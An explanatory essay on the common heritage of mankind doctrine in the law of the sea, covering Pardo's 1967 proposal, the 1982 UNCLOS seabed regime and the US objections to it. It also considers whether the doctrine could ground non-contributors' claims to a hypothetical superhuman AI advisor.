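# The common heritage of mankind doctrine and claims to a superintelligent advisor

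## What does "common heritage of mankind" mean?

The common heritage of mankind is a principle of international law about resources that lie outside every state's territory. Under this principle, no state, company or person may appropriate the resource, the international community manages it in common, and everybody has a claim on the benefits, including states that did nothing to develop the resource. Governments have written the principle into treaties on the deep seabed and the Moon. Newer texts tend to use "humankind" instead of "mankind", as in the agreement on marine life beyond national waters that came into force on 17 January 2026. Galindo (2026), in *International Lawyers and the Uses of the Notion of Common Heritage*, welcomes this change as a gain for gender justice.

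When a few states can reach something valuable that belongs to nobody, and the rest cannot and perhaps never will, governments have to decide who has a right to it. They can let whoever arrives first keep it, or leave it open for anyone with the right equipment to take what they can carry. Under the common heritage principle, those who cannot reach it also have a share in it. Lawyers have known the first two rules since Roman times. The common heritage principle entered the law in the late 1960s through a speech about the ocean floor.

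### Pardo's speech

Malta became independent in 1964, and Arvid Pardo was its first ambassador to the United Nations. In August 1967 he asked the General Assembly to take up the question of the seabed. On 1 November he introduced it to the Assembly's First Committee, speaking for more than three hours, according to Buttigieg's *Arvid Pardo* (2016). Some delegations were suspicious. A US congressman had already asked who had put the Maltese up to it, and whether they were a sounding board for the British. Pardo answered that nobody had put them up to anything.

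The morning half of the speech, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), is largely about geology, engineering and the law of title. It focuses on the manganese nodule, a potato-like lump of metal ore that lies loose on the deep ocean floor. Pardo took his figures from a 1965 book by the mining engineer John Mero. Mero had calculated that, at the 1960 rate of world consumption, the nickel in the nodules of the Pacific alone would last 150,000 years, against 100 years for known reserves on land; the copper would last 6,000 years, against 40. Mining, shipping and processing a ton of nodules would cost about $28.50 and yield metal worth between $40 and $100. On these figures, seabed mining looked likely to be very profitable soon, but Egede and Charles (2021) observe in *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction* that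 Pardo was too optimistic about the timing. His legal argument doesn't depend on the timing, because it concerns who would be able to mine.

That argument began with occupation, the existing rule in international law under which a state acquires unclaimed land by taking possession of it and administering it. The more remote the land, the less control the state has to show. Pardo recalled that nineteenth-century powers with a foothold on the African coast had claimed the interior behind it. By the same reasoning, a state could claim the ocean floor, which is extremely remote, while showing little control over it.

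The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf gave each coastal state the seabed next to its coast out to a depth of 200 metres and, past that, as far down as exploitation was possible, so the boundary moved outward as technology improved. Shigeru Oda, a Japanese jurist, concluded that the whole seabed counted as continental shelf and that a state's rights would therefore extend to the midpoint between its coast and the coast opposite. Pardo pointed out that, on this reading, whoever governed Guam, Clipperton or the Azores would hold millions of square miles of ocean floor. The United States was already leasing tracts well beyond its territorial waters, relying on an Interior Department memorandum that took the outer limit to be the greatest depth at which technology allowed exploitation.

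Pardo called it an utter illusion that poor coastal states would benefit from dividing up the ocean. He doubted that a state with the technology would leave a rich deposit alone merely because it lay across a theoretical line, in the zone of a state that could not mine it. Landlocked states would have no zone. He expected a scramble for the seabed larger than the colonial scramble for Asia and Africa, along with an arms race on the ocean floor and more dumping of radioactive waste. "The strong would get stronger, the rich richer," he told the committee, and even among the rich, two or three would pull ahead of the rest.

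In the afternoon he proposed that the Assembly declare the seabed beyond national jurisdiction a common heritage of mankind, which states would use for peaceful purposes and for the benefit of mankind as a whole. Governments should then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency to run the seabed as a trustee for all countries, not as a sovereign. Egede and Charles note that he did not want the General Assembly itself to be the trustee. Small states have the same vote there as large ones, and he thought, realistically, that the states with the technology would never accept that.

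Pardo did not coin the phrase. He quoted a July 1967 resolution in which a conference of more than 2,000 lawyers and judges had called the high seas "the common heritage of all mankind", and President Lyndon Johnson had spoken in 1966 of the deep seas as the legacy of all human beings. On Buttigieg's account, the new element was the demand for international management by and for everyone. A year later, in a speech that Pardo collected in *The Common Heritage* (1975), he spelled out what the phrase implied: peaceful use, freedom of access for all who share in the heritage, regulation to conserve it, responsibility for misuse, and an equitable distribution of the benefits.

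He also explained that he had said "heritage" rather than "property" because property in the Roman tradition includes the right to misuse a thing as well as to use it. The word "property" also draws attention to extraction and profit at the expense of everything else. Under his concept, people would have a right to use the heritage but not to own it, and the international community would have a duty to hand it on. If no one owns the seabed, a poor state cannot claim a share as an owner would claim rent, and must base its claim on the terms of the trust.

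### Decolonisation and the new economic order

The idea gained support because the membership of the United Nations had changed. Pardo, who had spent thirteen years in the UN division that dealt with colonial territories, now spoke for a former colony, and by 1967 there were enough such states to carry a vote. In 1964 the developing states had formed the Group of 77, the coalition through which they still negotiate. According to *The common heritage of mankind* (Bourrel, Thiele and Currie, 2016), its members saw the law of the sea they had inherited as a means of Western economic exploitation. Their campaign over the seabed merged with a wider one for a "New International Economic Order", a redistribution of resources and income between rich and poor states that the General Assembly endorsed in a declaration of 1 May 1974. The developing states wanted partnership rather than aid. *Ownership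 in the Deep Seas* (Ranganathan) describes schemes from the 1970s that would have made them equal partners in mining the seabed and regulating it, as a deliberate break with a colonial pattern in which the South supplied the site, received the aid and bought the products. Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, made the moral case in 1983 when he called the transfer of wealth from rich to poor "a matter of right" and not of charity.

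### Resolution 2749

The UN General Assembly responded to Pardo by setting up a committee of thirty-five states. A year later it made the committee permanent and expanded it to forty-two members. After three years of work, the Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (resolution 2749) on 17 December 1970. According to its voting record, 108 states voted in favour, none voted against and 14 abstained.

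The Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, together with its resources, the common heritage of mankind. It barred appropriation "by any means by States or persons, natural or juridical", which covers companies as well as governments. States were to explore and exploit the area for the benefit of mankind as a whole, regardless of where states were located, with particular regard to the needs of developing countries. They were also to conclude a universal treaty, with machinery to carry it out and to ensure that states shared equitably in the benefits.

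The General Assembly resolution is short and left out most of what governments would later fight over. It did not define where the area began, what the institution that would manage it would look like, or how to calculate a share. These omissions probably helped it win votes. A General Assembly resolution also does not bind states the way a treaty does, so a government could vote for the principle and wait to see the terms. The terms came with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), adopted in 1982. Its Part XI governs what lawyers now call the Area, the seabed and its subsoil beyond the limits of any state's jurisdiction.

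### The six elements, and how far states agree on them

Neither the Assembly in 1970 nor the drafters of UNCLOS defined "common heritage". Lawyers have instead drawn a list of elements out of the texts. The one in Völkerrechtsblog's *A New Liability Frontier?* (2025), an article on seabed mining by the United States, is typical:

1. no state or person may appropriate the area or its resources;
2. rights in the resources vest in mankind;
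3. states may use the area only for peaceful purposes;
4. states must protect its environment;
5. states share the benefits equitably;
6. a system of common management governs the whole.

These headings are fairly uncontroversial, but there is disagreement about what each one requires. Bourrel and colleagues point out that even the United States, which fought hard against the sharing rules in UNCLOS, did not object to the principle itself, and that Presidents Johnson and Nixon had both endorsed it.

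It is narrowest over appropriation. The ban does not stop mining. A company may lift nodules and sell the metal if it works under the agreed regime; what it may not do is claim the floor, or acquire rights to the minerals in some other way. (Whether a state that never joined the regime can mine outside it is a separate quarrel, and a live one.)

Vesting rights in mankind is harder, because mankind has no government or bank account. Bourrel and colleagues ask, without settling the question, whether the word stands for all states together or for interests that states fail to represent. Egede and Charles report a widely held view that it includes future generations as well as everyone now alive, and add that lawyers still dispute whether the principle amounts to common ownership or only to common management. The Assembly's 1970 text refers to equitable sharing "by States". A fisherman in a poor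 country is part of mankind, but on this wording the share goes to his government, and nothing in the resolution obliges the government to pass it on.

Some interpret peaceful use as allowing any military activity that the UN Charter permits, and others as allowing none. The idea of environmental protection has changed the most since its origins. Pardo worried about radioactive waste but assumed that mining was a good thing. Today some read the duty as requiring proper safeguards for mining, and others as a reason for a moratorium. Ranganathan describes a petition that Indigenous leaders from the Pacific brought in March 2023 to the International Seabed Authority, the body in Jamaica that manages mineral activities in the Area on behalf of mankind. Fifty-six Indigenous groups from thirty-four countries had signed it, and they wanted no mining at all.

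The most serious dispute is over the word "equitable". Industrial states, which have the capital and technology to mine, have suggested, led by the United States, that it means in proportion to investment. Developing states answer that shares must be equal or follow need. If shares follow investment, a state that invests nothing receives nothing, and the common heritage principle works like the rules of a joint venture. Only the developing states' reading keeps the feature that sets the principle apart. What counts as a benefit is also disputed. UNCLOS refers to financial and other economic benefits, and some lawyers argue that the data and knowledge miners gather should count too.

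Common management has a weak form and a strong one. Industrial states would have been content with a registry that only recorded national claims, whereas the Group of 77 wanted an international body that could do its own mining. The two sides reached a compromise in 1982.

These disputes reflect an underlying disagreement about what kind of thing the principle is. Pardo saw it as the foundation of a new legal order. In 2018 Michael Lodge, then secretary-general of the Authority, argued with a co-author that the phrase denotes only "a specific and limited legal status" and has no moral or philosophical content. Ranganathan quotes the remark as evidence of how far the idea has shrunk. Galindo traces how international lawyers interpreted the principle between 1967 and 1994 and finds that its meaning changed with the vocabulary of the day, from development and regulation to the free market. An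 appeal to "the common heritage principle" therefore settles little unless it is clear which version is meant.

### Four ideas that resemble it

Roman lawyers called a thing that belongs to no one *res nullius*. The first taker can claim it, and everyone else gets nothing. Unclaimed land is the standard example. Pardo cited the Eastern Greenland case of 1933, in which, as he read it, the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that colonising part of Greenland counted as effective occupation of the whole.

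Other things are *res communis*, open to all users and unable to belong to any of them. Hugo Grotius made this idea the basis of the freedom of the seas in a book of 1609, which grew out of his defence of the Dutch East India Company after one of its admirals had seized a Portuguese galleon. Fishing on the high seas still works broadly this way. No state may close off the water, any state may send boats, and the fish belong to whoever lands them. For navigation, this is more generous than first come, first served, since one ship's passage leaves the sea as it was. It is less generous for anything a user can take away. A state without a fleet has the same freedom to fish as Japan or Spain but catches nothing. In Buttigieg's reconstruction, Pardo complained that this kind of freedom let the technically advanced states share the spoils among themselves.

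A matter of common concern is a problem that states accept as everybody's business. Climate change is the main example. In 1988 Malta made its second common heritage proposal, asking the General Assembly to apply the doctrine to the climate. The Assembly chose instead to recognise climate change as a "common concern of mankind", and governments carried that wording into the 1992 climate convention. The label supports duties to cooperate and to limit harm. Rich states have also promised poorer ones money under the climate treaties, but they negotiate it as assistance, not as dividends from an atmosphere held in trust.

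Global public goods are a concept from economics, not law. A public good is one that people can't easily be kept from enjoying and that is non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others. The eradication of smallpox is a global example, since countries that gave nothing to the campaign are as free of the disease as those that paid for it. Outsiders can therefore benefit fully without the common heritage principle, but only because of the nature of the good. A mathematical proof is also non-rival, but if it is kept in a locked drawer, only the person with the key benefits, and the economic concept gives no one else a right to see it.

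Under the common heritage principle, a state with no ships, capital or coast has a right to part of what others bring up from the ocean floor, solely because it is part of mankind. As early as December 1967, according to the United Nations record, a delegate in the General Assembly claimed equal rights in the use of the ocean floor for landlocked developing countries.

### The superhuman advisor

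Suppose now that the valuable thing is a superhuman advisor, a hypothetical AI system that answers questions better than the best human experts in nearly every field and gives advice without acting on its own. A contributor is anyone who pays for it, builds it or hosts it, and everyone else is a non-contributor. These terms also fit the seabed. In 1967, the companies designing submersibles and the governments funding ocean research were contributors, and a landlocked state with no ships and no research budget was a non-contributor.

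A few firms, and the few states with power over them, would control a superintelligent advisor, and people outside that group might invoke Pardo's doctrine because they would depend on those who held it. A health ministry planning for an epidemic would be in this position, as would a small country's trade negotiators facing a delegation that had already consulted the advisor. The holders could set the price, favour their friends or withdraw access in a dispute. The other ideas offer little protection against this. A first-taker rule would let the holders keep the advisor. Freedom for all to build their own would be of little use to a poor state without the means to do so. An advisor is non-rival in some respects, since one good answer can serve any number of people, but its owner can still deny them access. Treating its risks as a common concern might lead to safety rules, but not to a right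 to use it. Only the common heritage principle offers non-contributors a basis for claiming a share as a right.

An obvious difficulty in applying the doctrine to a superintelligent advisor is that somebody would have to make it, whereas the nodules were on the ocean floor before anyone looked for them. Pardo's circle did not limit heritage to natural things. Pardo himself remarked that technology is constantly creating new resources. The philosopher Peter Serracino Inglott, whom Malta's prime minister had asked for ideas on what a small country could do for peace, recalled thinking that knowledge belonged to the common heritage even more clearly than the seabed did. But neither man was talking about a machine that a particular company had paid to build.

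## How was the 1982 seabed regime meant to give every state a share?

UNCLOS opened for signature at Montego Bay, Jamaica, on 10 December 1982, after more than fourteen years of work by over 150 countries. Its rules for the Area are in Part XI and two annexes. Annex III sets the terms on which companies could mine, and Annex IV is the statute of the Enterprise, the organ through which the Authority would itself mine the seabed on behalf of mankind. In 1994 governments set aside much of this design so that industrial states would join, but the 1982 text is probably still the most detailed attempt to turn the common heritage principle into working rules.

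### Title and the duty to share

Article 136 repeats the Assembly's 1970 declaration that the Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind. Article 137, reproduced in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, makes the ban on appropriation treaty law and forbids states to recognise claims that breach it. It also vests the rights to the resources in mankind and appoints the Authority to act on mankind's behalf.

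The treaty uses two words for ore to mark when a miner may sell it. Egede and Charles explain that "resources" are the minerals on or under the seabed, and "minerals" are what a miner has brought up. Nobody can sell the resources, so a company can own a nodule only once a licensed machine has picked it up.

Article 140 covers non-contributors. It carries over the 1970 duty to benefit mankind as a whole, with particular consideration for developing states, and extends that consideration to peoples not yet independent. It also requires the Authority to share the benefits equitably. The drafters left the formula for the shares to rules that the Authority would write later.

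If the treaty had stopped there, a landlocked state would have had a claim on some of the proceeds but no part in the work. The developing states wanted to take part. According to the introduction to the United Nations (2025) edition of the Convention, some industrialised nations wanted guaranteed access to the minerals under predictable rules, while countries that mined the same metals on land wanted assurances that seabed mining would not harm their economies.

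### Two kinds of miner

Delegates had been arguing since the late 1960s about who would do the mining. In March 1969 Kuwait's delegate to the UN's seabed committee proposed an international body that would organise all exploration and exploitation, usually in partnership with companies or governments and sometimes alone. That June the UN Secretary-General reported that an agency with exclusive rights could mine with its own staff, hire contractors, issue licences or form joint ventures, and that it might need about $100 million to start. The name "the Enterprise" dates from 1971, when thirteen Latin American and Caribbean countries used it in a working paper, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Legislative History of the “Enterprise” under the United Nations Convention* (2002).

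By 1982 the negotiators had settled on a system in which both the Enterprise and commercial operators would mine the seabed. Under article 153, the Enterprise would mine for the Authority. Companies, state-owned firms and states themselves could also mine, "in association with the Authority", if a state that had joined the Convention sponsored them. Each outside miner needed a contract, which the Authority could not revise without the miner's consent and could suspend or cancel only for serious, persistent and wilful violations or for defiance of a final ruling.

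This arrangement would have heavily favoured the companies if the Enterprise had needed to find its own sites. The companies had the survey ships and the geologists, and they would have taken the best sites before the Enterprise was ready to look. The drafters therefore required every company to find two mine sites and give up one of them.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to mine nodules in the Pacific. Its own state agrees to sponsor it, and the company pays the Authority $500,000 to process its application.

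Under article 8 of Annex III, the company has to propose an area large enough and valuable enough for two mining operations. It proposes 150,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Bangladesh. The company draws the dividing line itself, and it must make the two parts equal in estimated commercial value, which need not mean equal in size. Its samples show 12 kilograms of nodules on each square metre in the west and 8 kilograms in the east. If the metal content and the cost of mining are the same throughout, it can put the line here:

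- West: 60,000 km² × 12,000 tonnes per km² = 720 million tonnes of nodules
- East: 90,000 km² × 8,000 tonnes per km² = 720 million tonnes of nodules

The company then gives the Authority all its data on both parts, including maps, samples, and the abundance and metal content of the nodules. The Authority has 45 days to choose which part to keep, and can take another 45 if it asks an independent expert to check that the data are complete.

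Parents use the same method to divide a cake between two children. One cuts and the other chooses, so the cutter has every reason to cut evenly. The method works less well when the cutter knows more about the cake than the chooser does, as a mining company would know more about the seabed than the Authority. But a company that hid a rich patch in one half could not be sure of getting that half, because the Authority chose. It could just as easily leave the Enterprise with the better mine.

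The 1982 text sets no fixed maximum size for a site. The Authority was to make sites no smaller or larger than the work required, and an exploration site could be up to twice the size of the eventual mine. In 2000 the Authority's regulations on exploring for nodules set a maximum of 150,000 square kilometres for each contractor. Both parts of the example are well below that limit.

Annex III does limit how much seabed one sponsoring state can accumulate in the same neighbourhood. The Authority draws a circle of 400,000 square kilometres, with a radius of about 357 kilometres, around the centre of either part of the application. The state's existing nodule sites in that circle, excluding those in reserved areas, plus either part of the new application may not exceed 30 per cent of the circle, or 120,000 square kilometres. If the sponsor in the example already has 25,000 square kilometres nearby,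 adding the larger, eastern part of 90,000 brings the total to 115,000 and the application passes. If it has 40,000, the total is 130,000, and the Authority must refuse unless it finds that approval would not let the state monopolise mining or shut others out. Where several states sponsor a consortium, the Authority divides the area among them pro rata, so each of three equal partners would be assigned 30,000 square kilometres of the eastern part. A further rule stops any one state from holding more than 2 per cent of all the seabed open to companies.

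The Authority has little discretion to reject an application that meets these conditions. It considers applications in the order they arrive. A Legal and Technical Commission of fifteen experts reviews the plan of work and sends its recommendation to the Council, the Authority's executive organ of thirty-six states. If the Commission recommends approval and no Council member objects within fourteen days, the plan is approved automatically. If a member objects and conciliation fails, the plan is still approved unless the Council, excluding the sponsoring state, rejects it by consensus. This rule was a considerable concession to the industrial states, because developing countries could not outvote a qualified company.

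If the Authority keeps the west, the company gets the exclusive right to explore and mine nodules in the eastern 90,000 square kilometres, and the western 60,000 become a reserved area, open only to the Enterprise and developing states. Both changes take effect once the Council has approved the plan and the company has signed its contract. The Enterprise may mine the reserved area alone or with a partner, but if it chooses a partner, it must offer developing states a real opportunity to take part. It has no deadline to decide until a developing state, or a company that one sponsors and controls, gives notice that it wants the site. The Enterprise must then decide within a reasonable time, and if it declines, the Authority considers the developing state's plan.

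Under the confidentiality rules, the Authority may give the Enterprise the company's data on the reserved area, so the Enterprise gets the results of a survey it did not pay for. The Authority may not pass on the company's proprietary data about the eastern part, which is the company's own site.

### What the Enterprise needed to use its half

A surveyed site is worthless to an organisation with no ships, engineers or capital. The drafters dealt with each of the things a non-contributor lacked in a different part of the text:

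| What a non-contributor lacked | Device in the 1982 text | Where |
|---|---|---|
| A site | Reserved areas | Annex III, articles 8 and 9 |
| Data | Company surveys of the reserved area | Annex III, articles 8 and 14 |
| Technology | Compulsory sale of mining technology | Annex III, article 5 |
| Money | Loans and guarantees from all member states; payments by miners | Annex IV, article 11; Annex III, article 13 |
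| A vote | One vote per state in the Assembly | Article 159 |

Under article 5 of Annex III, every company that signed a contract undertook to make the technology it used on the seabed available to the Enterprise if the Authority asked. "Technology" covered the specialised equipment, the manuals and designs, training, and the legal right to use them. If the company used someone else's equipment, it had to get the owner's written promise to sell to the Enterprise too, or stop using it. A developing state that applied for the reserved area could rely on the same undertakings.

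The transfer was a forced sale, for which the Enterprise would pay on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions". The Enterprise could demand the technology only if it had failed to find an equally good alternative on the open market at a fair price. The obligation ran until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. If the Enterprise still could not get what it needed, the states involved in seabed mining had to take all feasible measures within their own legal systems to help. Companies saw even a paid transfer as a threat to their trade secrets, and the duty was among those governments dropped in 1994.

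Article 144 and article 15 of Annex III add a milder form of transfer, in which scientists and technicians from developing states would train with the companies and take part in their work at sea. As written, this is the only provision that would have left a developing state with skilled people of its own, whatever happened to the Enterprise.

Funding the Enterprise was harder, because it would need money years before it had anything to sell. Article 11 of the United Nations' *Annex IV. Statute of the Enterprise* provides for enough to explore and exploit one mine site, and to transport, process and market the metals. All member states together were to lend half the sum in long-term, interest-free loans. The Enterprise would borrow the other half, and all member states would guarantee the debt. Each state's share of the loans and guarantees would be based on the scale used for the UN's regular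 budget. If the first mine cost $1 billion, a state that pays 25 per cent of that budget would lend $125 million and guarantee $125 million. A state that pays 0.01 per cent would lend $50,000 and guarantee $50,000.

Membership required these contributions. Each state had to deposit promissory notes for its share of the loans within sixty days of the Convention's entry into force, and the Enterprise would cash them as it needed the funds. Commercial lenders would be repaid before governments. The Enterprise would also keep all its income for up to ten years after it started production, while companies were already paying the Authority. The richest states would therefore have borne most of the cost of setting up a competitor to their own companies.

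The Enterprise was still meant to operate as a business. Its statute requires it to follow "sound commercial principles" and allows only commercial considerations to influence its decisions. The Assembly would elect the fifteen members of its board, who would serve as individuals and could not take instructions from any government. The Enterprise would own the metals it produced, but could not sell them at a discount for political or charitable reasons. A developing country that needed copper for its power lines would therefore pay the same price as any other buyer. The country's share would come through the Authority's accounts, out of whatever profit the Assembly decided the Enterprise did not need to keep in reserve.

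The rest of the income was to come from the mining companies. Each contractor would pay $1 million a year from the start of its contract and, once it was producing, could choose between two schemes. The first was a charge on the market value of its processed metals, set at 5 per cent for the first ten years and 12 per cent after that. The second combined a smaller charge, of 2 per cent and later 4, with a share of the profits from mining. That share started at 35 per cent and could rise to 70 per cent on very high returns once the company had recovered its costs.

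Even at these rates, each country's share would have been small. Suppose a mine sells $400 million worth of metal a year. Under the simpler scheme, it pays the Authority $20 million a year in its first decade and $48 million a year after that. Divided equally among 150 states, that comes to about $133,000 each per year at first and $320,000 later. The actual shares would have been smaller, because article 173 requires the Authority to cover its administrative expenses first and allows it to spend the remainder on the Enterprise or on compensation as well as on sharing among states. One or two mines could not have redistributed much wealth, which may help to explain why the Group of 77 cared so much about having a mining organisation of its own.

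### Protecting countries that mined on land

Some non-contributors stood to lose from seabed mining. Zambia and Zaire depended on copper and cobalt exports, and large amounts of metal from the ocean floor could have lowered the price of both. Article 151 therefore set a ceiling on seabed production, calculated from nickel because the other metals come up in the same nodules in fairly fixed proportions.

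The ceiling depended on how fast the world's demand for nickel was growing. Statisticians would fit a trend line to the previous fifteen years of consumption. In any year, seabed miners together could produce no more than the growth in the five years before the first mine opened, plus 60 per cent of the growth since then. If the trend stood at 700,000 tonnes at the start of the calculation and rose by 3 per cent a year, it would reach about 811,500 tonnes after five years, an increase of 111,500. In the first year of mining it would rise by another 24,300 tonnes, of which seabed miners could add 60 per cent, or 14,600. The ceiling for that year would be about 126,000 tonnes. Land-based mines would keep all the sales they had at the start of the calculation, plus 40 per cent of the growth after seabed mining began.

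Within the ceiling, the Authority had to set aside 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise's first production, and no other plan of work could exceed 46,500 tonnes a year. In the example, this leaves 88,000 tonnes for companies, slightly less than two full-sized mines would produce. Companies would have needed a production authorisation as well as a contract, and if too many applied at once, some would have had to wait. The limits were to last at most twenty-five years. The Assembly was to set up a system of compensation or other assistance for developing countries that suffered serious losses anyway.

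The ceiling benefited land-based producers at the expense of nearly everyone else. If the companies had produced more, poor countries that imported their copper would have gained from cheaper metal, and all states would have received more from the Authority.

### Votes

Every member of the Authority has one vote in the Assembly, which the Convention describes as the Authority's supreme organ. Substantive decisions need two thirds of the members present and voting. The Group of 77 had well over a hundred members by 1982, so if it voted together it could expect to win. The Assembly would elect the Council, the Secretary-General and the Enterprise's board, approve the budget, and decide how to share the money.

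But the Assembly could approve rules for sharing the benefits only on the Council's recommendation, and it could only send back a recommendation it disliked. Four of the Council's thirty-six seats went to large consumers or importers of the metals, four to states with the largest investments in seabed mining, four to major exporters and six to developing states with special interests, such as landlocked or very populous ones. The Assembly would fill the remaining eighteen to balance the world's regions. The Council decided most questions by a majority of two thirds or three quarters, but benefit-sharing required consensus, which the Convention defines as the absence of any formal objection. A single investing state on the Council could therefore hold up the formula. The only check was a conciliation committee, which had fourteen days to find a compromise. The Council also needed consensus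 to adopt mining regulations and measures to protect land-based producers.

Developing states had one way around a veto. Fifteen years after commercial production began, the Assembly had to call a Review Conference to examine whether the system had worked, including whether the reserved areas had been mined as much as the companies' sites and whether states had shared the benefits equitably. If the conference could not agree on changes within five years, three quarters of the member states could adopt amendments, which would bind all members once three quarters had ratified them. Existing contracts would not change. Industrial states objected strongly to the prospect of being bound by new terms they had not accepted, although a majority unhappy with its share could not have imposed such terms until at least twenty years after commercial production began.

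## Why did industrial states resist the doctrine?

The United States helped design most of the provisions it later refused. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, proposed the system in which companies and the Enterprise would both mine. To win over the Group of 77, he offered finance and technology for the Enterprise, a review of the system after some years, and a temporary production limit tied to the nickel market. The negotiators had nearly finished by the summer of 1980. Then Ronald Reagan won the presidency, and in March 1981 his administration announced a review of US policy that lasted ten months.

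Reagan announced the result on 29 January 1982, in a statement that the Reagan Library (1982) reproduces. He said that most of the draft was acceptable but that major parts of the seabed regime were not. He would support a treaty that did not deter mining, assured qualified companies of access and gave states a voice that reflected their interests and contributions. The treaty also had to rule out amendments without each state's approval, set no bad precedents and be likely to win Senate approval. Three weeks later his negotiators met some of their foreign counterparts at a law school in Berkeley. Buderi and Caron (1985) published the speeches in *Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea*, where the two sides answer each other almost point by point.

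### Technology, money and markets

The 1982 rules would have required a company to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy an equivalent elsewhere. James Malone, Reagan's special representative to the conference, called this a forced sale of one of America's greatest assets, its capacity for invention. Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman from California who wanted a treaty, thought this requirement alone could turn enough senators against it. At the time, Washington was arguing over computer sales to the Soviet bloc, and some Americans feared that technology was their country's last great advantage.

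Paul Bamela Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee that negotiated the seabed rules, answered that developing states had never asked for free technology. Companies had told him they would want buyers anyway, to recover their research costs, and no company was developing every machine a mine needs. He admitted that if the technology was easy to buy, developing states hardly needed a compulsory rule, and industrial states had little reason to fight a rule nobody would invoke. He said developing states wanted insurance against a "commercial conspiracy" to shut the Enterprise out. The companies also had a reason to resist the rule, though Engo thought the problem was only ideological. A firm may be glad to sell a nodule collector at a price it likes but refuse to promise, before it has mined anything, to sell to a competitor at whatever price an arbitrator thinks fair.

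Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer on the US delegation, objected that American taxpayers would guarantee a quarter of the Enterprise's credit so that it could compete with American mining companies. Senator Lee Metcalf had earlier complained that the international community could "hand the bill to U.S. taxpayers and consumers", according to an article by the White House aide Doug Bandow in the Reagan Library's files. Malone thought the Enterprise's advantages would leave a sensible company little choice but to partner with it or with a developing country, and that the Enterprise might end up with a monopoly.

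Engo replied that the Enterprise would get only as many sites as everyone else together, and that the industrial states, as members of the Authority, would help run it. Alvaro de Soto, a Peruvian diplomat who spoke for the Group of 77, pointed out that its members had originally wanted the Authority to have a near-monopoly, but had given that up in return for Kissinger's offer of money and technology. These replies answer the fear of monopoly fairly well. The two sides still understood the money differently, since Ratiner saw it as a subsidy to a rival, while de Soto saw it as what industrial states had agreed to pay for letting their companies mine at all.

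The dispute over the production ceiling was between buyers and sellers of metal. Ratiner said that the United States consumed about a quarter of the world's raw materials and had no interest in a rule that would raise their price. He was also worried about manganese, which is needed to make steel. American officials and mining companies expected that some time after 1990 most of the world's manganese ore would be in South Africa and the Soviet Union. Ratiner thought it foolish to let an organisation control access to an alternative supply if land-based producers would have more influence in it than the United States.

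Some rich countries supported the ceiling, as did poor ones. Alan Beesley, Canada's ambassador to the conference, said that his country's major mines were running at 60 per cent of capacity because of overproduction elsewhere, and that one company had closed its operations in Guatemala and cut back in Indonesia. Engo cited the 1970 Declaration, in which the General Assembly said that seabed mining should do as little harm as possible to countries that depend on raw materials. Ratiner answered that this statement was only in the preamble and that the United States had never accepted it as a rule for the treaty. De Soto responded to the American fear of another OPEC by saying that he had spent years trying to organise a copper cartel and that it could not be done.

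### Votes and amendments

Malone complained that the United States would probably be one of the Authority's largest contributors and the largest consumer of its metals, yet had no guaranteed seat on the Council, while the Soviet bloc had three. Control over American access to the seabed would pass to competitors and to land-based producers that might prefer no seabed mining at all.

In *Mining the Seas for a Brave New World* (1981), Walter Berns of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, took the complaint further. He compared joining the Authority with ratifying the US Constitution, since both meant handing over rights to a new government. The Americans of 1787 shared a language and a history, yet trusted themselves so little that they built in checks, balances and independent courts. Berns argued that the Authority would have every kind of tyranny among its members,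 and that its judges would have no power to strike down its rules. He was right about the rules, although under the Convention a company could still sue over how the Authority applied them to it.

Engo argued against giving industrial states a permanent privilege in return for their contributions, which they would pay only in the early years, until the Authority could support itself. He added that the Western states had drafted the first two categories of Council seats themselves, and that a majority could not reject a qualified company's application. He also said most delegations did not want another veto after experiencing "the proven tyranny of the minority" in the UN Security Council. The conference made a concession before the final vote, and the adopted text reserves a Council seat for the largest consumer of the metals, which was then the United States.

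The United States had a stronger case on amendments. Under the February draft, a Review Conference could change the seabed regime, and the change would bind every member once two thirds had ratified it. Ratiner said that this provision alone made the treaty impossible to ratify. A state could withdraw, but Malone thought this was not a real option for a country whose companies had already invested heavily in mining. Engo replied that if amendments needed everyone's agreement, the states that were doing well under the existing rules could block changes forever. Both objections had merit, since the draft rule would bind states to terms they had rejected and a unanimity rule would make a temporary compromise permanent. The conference raised the threshold to three quarters, but Reagan still objected.

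He also objected that "national liberation movements" might receive money, because the Convention required the Authority to consider the needs of peoples not yet independent. McCloskey said the prospect of funds for the Palestine Liberation Organization could by itself kill the treaty in the Senate. Engo pointed out that the Council would have to approve any such payment by consensus, so one objecting member could stop it.

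### The fear of a precedent

Reagan's fifth objective for the Law of the Sea treaty was that it set no "undesirable precedents for international organizations". Malone listed the precedents Reagan had in mind: limits on production, protection for mines on land, and compulsory transfer of technology. Berns feared that the treaty's supporters saw it as the first step towards the New International Economic Order, and that after the seabed they would declare wealth in general to be the common heritage of mankind.

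Engo said that without concrete examples he found this objective hard to understand. But the fear had a basis, because the Group of 77 had openly connected the seabed to its plans for the world economy, and Nyerere spoke of a right to the transfer of wealth, not only to a share of nodules. Reassurances about the clause itself also don't answer this kind of objection, since a compulsory licence for a nodule collector might cost its owner almost nothing, while the same rule applied to computers, medicines or an advanced AI system could cost a great deal.

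### Locke's argument

Some objections were to particular clauses, but Robert Goldwin, a colleague of Berns, attacked the common heritage principle itself in "Locke and the Law of the Sea", an essay in *Commentary* in June 1981. According to Berns, the essay concludes that a resource in the common heritage belongs to nobody and is worthless to everyone until somebody makes it his own.

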